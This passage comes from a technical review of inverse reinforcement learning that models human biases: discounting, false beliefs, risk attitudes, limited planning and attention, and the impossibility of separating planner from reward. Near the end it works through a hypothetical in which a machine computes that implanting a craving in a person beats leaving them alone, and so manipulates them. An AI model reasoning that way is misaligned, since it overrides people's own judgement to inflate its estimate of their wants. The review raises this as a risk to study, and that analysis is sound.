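In Skalse and Abate's gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. Going home at any point gives 0. With k = 1 and no noise, the full plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. The naive person buys the membership and never uses it. The sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

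Let B be the benefit of exercise to a naive person, which is 30 in the example. The person joins only if B is above 27 and skips the session only if B is below 32, so an observer who models the bias can infer from an unused membership that B is between 27 and 32. An exponential discounter would never join and then skip, whatever B was, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting has to attribute the behaviour to noise or suppose that the person values membership itself.

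But the range depends on k. At k = 0.5 the benefit must lie between 23.3 and 24, and at k = 2 between 31.7 and 48. An observer who doesn't know k therefore has to infer the bias and the benefit together, and a strong bias with a large benefit can explain the same behaviour as a mild bias with a smaller benefit.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues apply this to a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting up close and disappointing afterwards.

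In one scene, the person takes the shortest route to the café, passes the second doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Someone who wanted a doughnut from the start would probably have gone to the first branch, which was closer. A naive planner might take this route because they prefer the café from a distance but give in when they reach the shop. In another scene, the person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop, as a sophisticated planner would. A sophisticated person has no such detour in the gym example, so if they stay at home, we can infer only that B is below 32 and could even be 0.

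The model also includes beliefs, such as the probability the person assigns to the noodle shop being open. The person updates this probability by Bayes' theorem after seeing the shop, and averages over both possibilities when planning. Suppose the shop is closed and lies along the longer route. Someone who wrongly thinks it is open might go that way for noodles and settle for the café. If the person already knows the shop is closed, the walk provides no information about how much they like noodles.

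The observer has five unknowns: the utilities, the beliefs, the discounting strength k, the noise β, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Evans and colleagues give each a uniform prior over a limited range and divide the continuous ones into a grid of values. The planner computes the probability of the observed walk for every combination, and Bayes' theorem turns these probabilities into a joint posterior. They write the planner as a short program in a language that does the inference automatically, so adding another bias means editing a few lines.

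For the walk that ends at the second doughnut shop, the posterior concentrates on two explanations, very high noise or naive planning. If the person is naive, they must prefer the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. The same reasoning explains why the model's estimate for a café preference is 0.59 after two doughnut meals and one at the café. The café visit was the one with the detour, and someone who avoids temptation when they can, and otherwise gives in, may well eat more doughnuts than they would like.

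### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues invented these walks, so nobody knows the true preferences behind them. They therefore compared the model with human judges, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people watched two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, then saw one of the two scenes. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations, drawn from the most common in a pilot study, on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the doughnut scene and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

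In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the scenes without seeing earlier trips or being told what the walker knew, and wrote their own explanations. Most explanations fell into three categories: the walker had a false belief, simply preferred that restaurant, or was responding to temptation. The model also ranked these three highest, although this was a mild test because the only remaining category was "other". Both the participants and the model favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. The model did so because temptation produces these walks only for a narrow range of utilities, just as only a narrow range of benefits explains an unused gym membership.

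In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54 per cent concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59, but the 54 per cent is a share of people and the 0.59 is a degree of confidence. Their margin of error of 7 points also includes a 50-50 split, and a 95 per cent margin for 50 people answering one question would normally be about 14 points. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count meals than that the model's figure is right.

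Agreement between a model and human judges can't show that either the model or the judges are correct. If people are too quick to see temptation in others, a model that matches their judgments will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

### What the right discounting model leaves open

Suppose the observer has the correct model of the planner and knows that two gym members are naive with k = 1. The first has the rewards given above. The second gets 1 from owning a membership card, 2 from the exercise, and −6 afterwards from a sore back.

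At the gym door, exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 to the second person, the same as to the first. Joining is worth 1 to both, although the second person never intends to exercise. Both buy the membership and go home. If they choose by softmax, their action probabilities are identical at every β.

But their interests are quite different. Without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 in total to the first person and −3 to the second, who does best by buying the card and going home. A machine meant to help people overcome their impatience should encourage only the first person to exercise, but both people's recorded behaviour is the same.

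Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is almost universal in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. If actions have some influence on what comes next, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated planners, even with unlimited data. The theorem excludes the case where the exponential discount rate equals the weight the person gives to the next step (one half when k = 1), but a second theorem shows that the same ambiguity remains in some environments even then.

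Potential shaping causes the damage, as it did when the observer's discount rate was slightly wrong. Here the damage occurs even though the observer has made no mistake, because correcting a person's discounting means using their reward function with a different discount function from the one that produced the behaviour.

As before, an algorithm need not choose the misleading reward function. Its prior might reasonably favour the hypothesis that people dislike exercise but benefit from it later. Choices in new situations can also help tell the two reward functions apart. If the two gym members had to decide one step in advance, exercising would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first and 2/2 − 6/3 = −1 to the second, so they would choose differently.

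Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of planner fits people best. The sophisticated planner also needs a rule for breaking ties. When a later self is indifferent between two actions, the earlier self may strongly prefer one, so the same reward function can lead to several different sophisticated policies. They assume that people choose tied actions with equal probability.

### False beliefs about what actions do

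The people in the restaurant example may be wrong about whether a shop is open. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do, like a driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models someone who plans nearly optimally for a world that doesn't behave as they think. It uses a maximum causal entropy planner, with the transitions the person believes in place of the real ones.

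The observer has to infer those beliefs from the person's actions, because the record doesn't include what the person expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues do this in two stages. First they watch the person attempt tasks whose rewards are known, and search for the believed transitions that make the person's actions most probable. The Q-values and these transitions must satisfy the Bellman equation, so the algorithm adds a penalty for any mismatch. They then keep the learned beliefs fixed and run ordinary IRL on tasks whose rewards are unknown.

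One known task isn't enough to identify a person's false beliefs about what their actions do. If they are heading for a single target, a belief that every button leads straight there explains anything they press. With several targets, the same belief has to explain movements in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also try limiting the possible beliefs to confusions between actions. The person may think "left" does what "down" really does, but can't believe in moves that no button produces.

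Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated person in a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled buttons. IRL with the real transitions failed to learn useful rewards, while IRL with the learned beliefs recovered accurate ones. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They note that their algorithm can run without known rewards, but that it then usually fails to find the right beliefs. They connect the difficulty of estimating both at once with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

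Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their actions were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this to build an assistant that works out where the player expects an action to take the craft, then carries out whichever action will take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

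The study with people didn't test reward inference, and nobody could check the inferred beliefs against what the players thought. A player who understands the physics but reacts late might also look like someone who believes the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may know the true rules but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much computation. The assistant can be useful whether a player has a false belief or slow reactions, but explaining the physics would help only with the false belief.

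### Attitudes to risk

The planners described so far in this section average over chance outcomes, so they rate a sure 50 the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Many people prefer the sure 50. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues aim to represent both this preference and a dislike of not knowing the odds.

They illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the first urn when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, which suggests that they think the second has fewer red balls. But they also choose the first urn when offered $10 for a black ball, which suggests the opposite. No single belief about the second urn's mixture explains both choices.

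A set of beliefs does. Suppose the person considers any share of red balls from 30 to 70 per cent possible, and judges each bet by the worst case. A bet on either colour from the second urn is then worth only $3, compared with $5 from the first. Majumdar and colleagues model a person's assessment of an uncertain cost Z in this way:

ρ(Z) = the largest average of Z under any probability distribution in a set P.

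The person is neutral about risk if P contains only the true distribution, and cares only about the worst outcome if P contains every distribution. The observer starts by assuming that P contains every distribution. Each observed action then rules out some of them, because a person who considered those distributions possible would have acted differently.

Ten people played a driving game in which they had to follow another car as closely as possible without overtaking it. The leading car picked a new speed or direction at random every two seconds. Some players dropped back before each change in case the leader slowed down, while others stayed close throughout. After one minute of training data, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten players, with up to about 30 per cent less error. For one player, its error was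 twice as large. The inferred set P for that player still included nearly every distribution, which may mean that one minute of data was too little.

The method also cannot restore a distribution to P once an action has removed it, so a player who begins cautiously and grows bolder still counts as cautious. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, instead combines the risk model with softmax noise and fits P and the cost weights together. In a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, the new model predicted the distance to the leading car better for all ten participants, by 3 to 22 per cent.

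In Singh and colleagues' study, the risk model's effect on the inferred costs differed between drivers. For the most cautious driver, the weights hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from P. For another cautious driver, the weight on staying close to the leading car was 0.64 with the risk model and 0.23 with the risk-neutral model, which treated caution as indifference to falling behind. The higher weight fits better with the instruction to all drivers to follow as closely as possible, but the driver's true weights are unknown.

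The most cautious driver behaved as if the leading car would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. Participants never learned the true probabilities, so this driver may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and wanted a margin of safety. The set P represents both explanations in the same way, but a machine acting for the driver should correct a misjudgement and respect a wish for safety.

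### Distorted values and probabilities

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both rewards and probabilities before applying the softmax. It raises gains to a power between 0 and 1 and treats losses similarly, with an extra multiplier for loss aversion. It replaces each probability p with a weight,

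w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c).

At c = 0.6, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 13 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance gets about 78 per cent.

In one experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most people built the stable tower. The noise model cannot predict this at any β, because the stable tower is worth slightly less on average. If the model raises gains to the power 0.5 and keeps the probabilities unchanged, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0.

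They also asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, although accelerating had the higher expected reward. When one option had a much higher expected reward than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, so the bias mattered mainly in close decisions.

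Prospect theory fitted the choices much better than the noise model did in both experiments, but this is weak evidence for its formulas. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the shares of people choosing each option, then measured how well it reproduced the same shares. With only two options, any model flexible enough to favour either one can do well. A laboratory test is more persuasive. Its ten participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, and finished faster when the robot used prospect theory to anticipate which cup they would reach for.

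Kwon and colleagues knew the rewards and probabilities, so they tested predictions of behaviour rather than inferences about rewards. A rough calculation shows what an observer who assumes people are risk-neutral might infer. Suppose the observer knows that the stable tower is worth 20 points and that the other tower stands 20 per cent of the time, and sees 75 per cent of people choose the stable one. At β = 1, the observer infers that the unstable tower's prize is 94.5 points, when the true prize is 105. At β = 0.1, the observer infers 45.

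*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) infers a person's value function from behaviour over many steps. It gives the function a form based on prospect theory and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. Singh and colleagues object that the observer must choose the form of the risk model in advance and solve the planning problem again after every adjustment.

### When the stated bias is the wrong one

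When a person decides not to join the gym, observers who assume different biases draw different conclusions about how much the person values exercise. An observer who assumes no discounting concludes that the benefit of exercise is below 17. One who assumes naive planning with k = 1 concludes that it is below 27, and one who assumes sophisticated planning concludes that it is below 32. If the person values exercise at 30 but knows they would never go, only the third observer's range includes the true value.

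The third observer, who assumes sophisticated planning, can make the opposite mistake to the first and take a lack of interest for a bias. Someone who doesn't discount at all and would get a benefit of only 10 from exercise has a good reason to stay away. The observer will still think the benefit could be as high as 32, and may press the person to join.

Similarly, three explanations fit the walk that ends at the second doughnut shop, and each calls for different help. If the walker didn't know that the nearer branch was open, a helpful machine should tell them. If they prefer the second branch, it should leave them alone. If they were on their way to the café, it might suggest another route. A machine whose planner contains only one of these explanations will offer everyone the same help.

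Including every known bias avoids committing to one, but makes the inference harder. If each unknown can take ten values, each additional unknown multiplies the number of possible people by ten, and the planner must compute a plan for each person. More unknowns also give the observer more ways to explain the same actions, so the answer depends more on the prior.

Some people will still behave in ways that the listed biases don't explain. A learner driver may hesitate because they don't yet know how quickly the car stops. A planner that includes only attitudes to risk would treat this hesitation as a lasting fear of collisions.

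## Models of limited planning and attention

Each bias in the last section needed its own change to the planner. Many biases may instead arise because people have too little time and attention to work out the best plan. If so, an observer could model that limit once and derive the biases from it.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turns this idea into a method for psychologists. The researcher describes the problem a person faces, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each takes, then works out which way of thinking best balances results against that time and effort. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumed limits. For example, people choosing repeatedly between two options that sometimes pay out tend to pick each about as often as it pays, although they would earn more by always picking the better one. Lieder and Griffiths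 cite a calculation that if imagining an outcome takes at least a third as long as acting, the best use of time is to imagine only one outcome per choice, which produces the observed pattern. Higher stakes justify more thought, and people do pick the better option more often when payments rise.

### Why hard problems cause more errors

As shown earlier, the softmax can also be derived from a penalty for making choices less random, but that penalty does not depend on how hard it is to work out what the options are worth. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the path to the orange star becomes harder to find but not longer, the agent settles for the blue star.

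Suppose the orange star is better than the blue star by 4 in both mazes. At β = 1, the softmax predicts that the agent will go to the blue star 1.8 per cent of the time in either maze. Suppose also that finding the orange star in the harder maze requires looking eight steps ahead, and the agent looks that far on only 40 per cent of trips. It will go to the blue star there about 60 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes softmax noise and sees only the harder maze will conclude that the agent prefers blue.

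The two models also disagree about easy choices. If two identical cartons of milk differ in value by 0.01 because one costs a penny more, the softmax at β = 1 predicts that almost half of shoppers will buy the more expensive one. A shopper who reads both prices will nearly always buy the cheaper one. Raising β to 500 would fix this prediction, but the model would then predict almost no errors in the harder maze.

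### Failed plans as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. Each time, the person examines a limited number of states, drawn at random. The search favours states with a low value of

f(s) = (cost of getting to s) + (estimated distance from s to the goal),

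and examines each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where γ here sets how random the search is. When the search budget runs out, the person heads for the last state the search selected. They plan again when they reach it or when something unexpected happens. This model still uses a softmax, but the randomness is in the thinking, and the person carries out the resulting plan exactly.

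In one of their test environments, a person collects single-use keys to unlock doors and reach one of three coloured gems. In a simplified case, the person has one key, the red gem is behind one door, and the blue gem is behind two. The person could fetch more keys first, but walks past the red gem's door and unlocks the first of the two doors to the blue gem, which leaves them trapped with no key.

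Most people would guess that this person wanted the blue gem and didn't think far enough ahead. An observer using the noise model can't infer this from the unlocking, because that move leaves both gems out of reach. If the gem the person wants is worth 10, the move is worse than the best alternative by 10, whichever gem it is. At β = 1, with two actions to choose from, the move therefore has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under both goals, and the observer learns nothing from it. Suppose instead that a person who wants the blue gem has a 30 per cent chance of ending the search before noticing the second door, and that a person who wants the red gem has a 1 per cent chance of opening this door. An observer who starts undecided is then 97 per cent sure that the person wants the blue gem.

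There are too many possible plans to check them all, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a sample of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the person moves, the algorithm gives more weight to guesses that match the person's actions, and it extends a plan only when the person reaches its end. Ten guesses per goal were enough in the paper's main tests.

They compared the algorithm with Bayesian IRL using softmax noise and with the judgments of eight people who watched ten trajectories, six of which were inefficient or failed. The algorithm's goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one trajectory, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for another. People and the new algorithm revised their estimates of the goal, but Bayesian IRL did not, because softmax noise makes it fairly likely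 that an agent will undo a move by chance.

A larger set of simulations used known goals. Half of the design favoured the new algorithm, because its own model of the planner generated the inefficient trajectories. A quarter of the way through the gem trajectories, the new algorithm ranked the right goal first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for IRL. By three quarters of the way through, IRL was ahead, with 80 per cent to 74. This version of IRL had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given the states the agents would visit and could concentrate its calculations there. Without that information, it did no better than chance.

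Five people also produced 30 trajectories each. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, the algorithm identified the right gem 79 per cent of the time. In a task where people spelled one of five words with blocks, it identified the right word 73 per cent of the time at the same point. It therefore works reasonably well on people whose real planning method is unknown. But picking one goal from a short list is easier than recovering a reward function, which also requires working out how much more the person wants one gem than another.

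### Inferring how much a person thought

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the distribution of search budgets in advance. Jacob and colleagues estimate it from behaviour together with the reward function. If b is the number of steps of computation, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b),

where the sum runs over possible budgets. The algorithm looks for the reward function R and the budget probabilities P(b) that best explain what the person does.

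Computing this sum could require a separate run of the planner for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid that by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and give an answer. A search that looks 20 steps ahead produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so evaluating all 20 budgets takes about as long as evaluating the largest.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits of different value. Their method recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new states. Boltzmann rationality with a fitted β predicted 20 per cent, and its β hardly differed between agents that looked one step ahead and those that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute their method's remaining errors to the inferred rewards, which would mean that an observer can know exactly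 how far someone plans and still infer the wrong rewards. The agents also chose partly at random, though, which may explain some of the errors.

For human data, they used records of online chess, where the goal is known, and fitted a separate distribution of budgets to each group of players. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The method did not require this pattern, so the pattern is good evidence that the budgets measure something like thought. The gain in prediction was small. The method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a model that varied a different setting of the search and 42.1 per cent for one that imitated players without searching.

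The other human data came from 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. Here a larger budget means more rounds of reasoning about how the other person will understand a word. Speakers in the weakest pairs seemed to use words literally, while those in stronger pairs sometimes took the listener's view into account. Accounting for this difference made almost no difference to how well the method inferred which colour the speaker meant. With pairs grouped by skill, it was right 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a softmax model.

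### Inferring what a person overlooks

People can also make mistakes when they plan well but overlook something important. Banerjee and colleagues use the term *attention-aware inverse planning* for the problem of estimating what a person tends to overlook. Their example is driving, where nobody can keep track of every car, cone and patch of ice.

In their model, a driver starts by choosing a *construal*, the set of objects to keep in mind. The driver then follows the best policy for a scene containing only those objects. The value of a construal C is

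VOR(C) = V(s, π_C) − (number of objects in C).

Here π_C is the policy the driver plans using C, and V(s, π_C) is the reward the driver actually gets from this policy in the full scene. Leaving out a harmless parked car saves 1 and loses nothing, while leaving out a car in the next lane also saves 1 but may cause a crash.

Drivers also have habits of attention that don't depend on the value of a construal. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice everywhere, while someone from southern California may never think of it. The model gives each kind of object a weight λ, which is positive if the driver tends to notice it and negative if the driver tends to ignore it. The probability of a construal is

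P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + Σ λᵢ × nᵢ(C)),

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of kind i in the construal.

Suppose ignoring a patch of ice near some traffic cones would lower a driver's reward by 3 on average, while attending to it would lower the reward by 1. Attending is better by 2, and an unbiased driver does so 88 per cent of the time. A driver with a weight of −10 on ice favours ignoring the patch by 8 and almost never notices it. If the ice is beside parked cars and ignoring it would lower the reward by 40, the same driver notices it, because attending is favoured by 40 − 1 − 10 = 29. In a similar scene from Banerjee and colleagues, a driver with a weight of −10 crosses the first of two icy patches but avoids the second, while a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

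The observer sees the driver's actions but not the construal, and so sums over every construal the driver might have used:

P(trajectory | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) × π_C(a₁ | s₁) × π_C(a₂ | s₂) × …

The estimated weights are those that make the observed trajectories most probable. This reverses the usual IRL problem, because the reward function is known and the observer infers the bias.

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10, and hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip. Ice makes the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the observer 125 trajectories from each driver. The observer recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked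 cars less well. Ignoring a parked car risks such a large penalty that drivers with quite different weights all attend to it, so their behaviour reveals little about the weight.

They then checked whether IRL could explain the same kind of behaviour as a preference. In one scene, a simulated driver with a weight of −10 on ice made 100 trips. The IRL model was given the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust β, as well as the discount rate and the rate of completely random actions. Even the best-fitting version behaved much more erratically than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, but the IRL policy crossed mainly the first.

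Banerjee and colleagues chose this scene to show that such a failure can happen, so it doesn't indicate how often it does. They also allowed IRL only a few adjustments to the reward. The logarithmic reward described earlier could match the driver's behaviour in that scene but not in a new one with the ice somewhere else, whereas a tendency to overlook ice carries over to the new scene.

For a more realistic test, they picked ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which the driver interacted closely with other vehicles. Computing an optimal policy for every construal would have taken too long, so they used a driving policy already trained in a simulator and hid vehicles from it. Each construal contained just one other vehicle, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 construals instead of the 32,768 possible if any combination were allowed. The weights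 described how attention depended on another vehicle's direction from the driver, its heading and whether it was getting closer.

They simulated 215 drivers with different weights and gave the observer 12 minutes of driving from each, split into 80 nine-second trajectories. The observer recovered all three weights reliably. In a separate test with 1.5 to 75 minutes of data, the estimates improved little after about 12 minutes. Evaluating the 166 construals took an hour on one graphics processor, and estimating each driver's weights then took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

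This test used real roads and real movements of other vehicles, but the driver whose attention the observer inferred was always simulated. The results show that the method can recover biases in drivers who follow its model, and that 12 minutes of data can be enough, but they don't show that people attend to traffic in this way. Real drivers also look around during a trip, while the simulated drivers kept their first construal to the end. Banerjee and colleagues list attention that changes during a trip, human data, and joint inference of rewards and attention as future work.

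Joint inference would need evidence that distinguishes failing to notice something from not caring about it. A driver who slides into a cone may have missed the ice or may not mind hitting cones. Trips on dry roads would help distinguish the two, since a driver who only missed the ice would still steer around the cones.

### Specifying the limits

A model of limited planning replaces a list of biases with assumptions about the mind's limits. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, the psychologist Cvetomir Dimov argues that uncovering these limits is the bottleneck, because even simple behaviour depends on most of the mind. Dimov suggests taking them from existing models of the whole mind, which researchers have tested on hundreds of tasks. Lieder and Griffiths agree that the problem is serious, but reply that assuming people make the best use of their limited abilities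 helps to identify the limits, since it rules out most other explanations of the same behaviour.

This reply is less useful in IRL because their method starts with a known goal. When the goal is also unknown, either a limit or a preference can explain the same choice, as with the unused gym membership. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) finds the same ambiguity among people who share a reward function but plan with different discount rates. More reward functions fit the data when the observer doesn't know those rates.

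A model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about how far ahead they plan. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) shows that assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results when data is limited. A short horizon allows fewer policies, so the algorithm is less likely to overfit. An observer who picks the horizon that predicts best may therefore conclude that a far-sighted person is short-sighted.

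Researchers could measure limits on planning and attention in tasks with known rewards and then apply them to other tasks, as with a calibrated β. Kim and colleagues, in their study of road crossing and overtaking, cite experiments in which models with a limited planning horizon explained human choices better than a model that planned all the way ahead. But they also cite evidence that a person's planning depth changes within a single task, so a depth measured in one situation may not hold in another.

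### The cost of inference

Planning takes a lot of computation, and an observer must simulate it for many possible goals and limits. The three methods above each depend on a shortcut, and the computation grows again when goals are more complex than reaching a gem. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers household tasks for a robot from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes short computer programs, each describing a possible intention, such as putting the utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner then helps to score how sensible the demonstration would be under each intention, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs.

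Exact scores would require solving many long planning problems, so Zandonati and colleagues use a faster approximation. With one demonstration, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods without this scoring, and with three it was 28 points higher. Their model of the demonstrator still assumes softmax noise in both the choice of plan and the movements that carry it out. Explicit planning makes it practical to infer complicated intentions, but a demonstrator who consistently picks a poor plan could still mislead the robot.

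### Biases with other causes

In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus doubt that limited computation explains much of human error. They cite parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords and the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies. They add that if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, the claim that people do the best they can within their limits becomes meaningless.

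Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use this claim to generate hypotheses and don't assert that people are perfectly adapted. A way of thinking that works well on average will still fail in some situations, and human memory may suit older problems, such as finding one's way, better than remembering ten-digit numbers. In research they cite, people's planning achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between results and time spent, but matched the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. A psychologist can use such mismatches to revise the model, but an observer who is using the model to infer what someone wants may mistake them for preferences.

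Some errors seem to have little to do with the amount of computation. In an example from a third commentary, one heavy box can feel heavier than a group of three boxes that includes it. Lieder and Griffiths respond by showing that noisy perception combined with reasonable expectations about size and density could produce this illusion. Their explanation makes the illusion look more rational but doesn't derive it from limited planning.

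Framing effects raise a similar difficulty. Many people prefer saving 200 out of 600 patients for certain to a gamble that saves the same number on average, but choose the gamble when they hear the certain option described as 400 deaths. Subtracting 200 from 600 is easy, so a limit on how many steps people plan ahead doesn't predict the reversal. Limited attention might predict it, if people consider only the number they hear. Listeners might instead take the wording as a hint about what the speaker recommends. In that case, an observer would need a model of conversation, and telling people to think for longer might not change their choice.

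## Learning the bias from data

The planners in the last two sections all depend on a researcher's idea of how people go wrong. When nobody is sure what causes an error, as with framing effects, researchers can try to have a flexible algorithm learn the planner and the reward function together from behaviour. The algorithm cannot do this without some further assumption, however much data it has.

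### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer has to split this policy into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function fits the policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy.

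Take the commuter who uses route A every day because they falsely believe the bridge on route B is shut. All of these explanations predict the same trips:

- The commuter wants a short journey and is wrong about the bridge.
- The commuter wants nothing and takes route A out of pure habit.
- The commuter wants to be on route A and plans perfectly.
- The commuter hates route A and always does what they hate most.
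- The commuter wants a long journey, is wrong about the bridge, and always picks the route that looks worst for that purpose.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the first explanation gives the last one. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, behaves as p would given its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a perfect maximiser of one reward function behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative.

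In ordinary IRL, watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity about what they want. Adding environments doesn't help here, because the policy already specifies what the person does in every environment, and all five explanations still fit it.

A machine that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the machine must choose between two options whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible loss is 2, and a machine that picks either option could lose that much. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, which is the lowest limit any strategy can guarantee.

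The ambiguity also gives a machine a reason to manipulate people. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, they may have wanted it, or the advert may have overridden their judgement. Suppose a machine assigns only a 1 per cent probability to the view that people really want whatever it makes them pursue. Leaving a person alone is worth 5. Implanting an easily satisfied craving is worth 4.9 if judged by the person's original wants, and 100 if the craving counts as a real want. The expected value of implanting it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.9 = 5.85, which is more than 5, so the machine implants the craving.

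### Why preferring simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy takes a million bits. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns this pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that program into a pair that explains nothing, for example by giving reward 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to every other action. If the added instructions take 100 bits in total, the new pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The same reasoning applies to the commuter who wants nothing and the one who hates route A. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs *degenerate*,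 and they are always nearly as short as the simplest pair that fits.

The true pair could be much longer, because it specifies how large a mistake the person makes in every situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner must reproduce such differences. The degenerate pairs imply either that the person never makes a mistake or that they make the same one every time.

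Armstrong and Mindermann also note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and that the order of survey questions can change how someone describes their own values. They conclude that splitting a policy in the way people find reasonable requires information that the policy doesn't contain. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a reasonable split.

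The conjecture may be wrong, because a complicated explanation can be the shortest one. A table of every move a chess program would make is enormous, but the program is short, and it contains both a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions. If human behaviour also comes from a planner working on a reward function, the shortest description of the behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would strongly favour the true pair. But a brain may not keep its goals separate from its planning as a chess program does.

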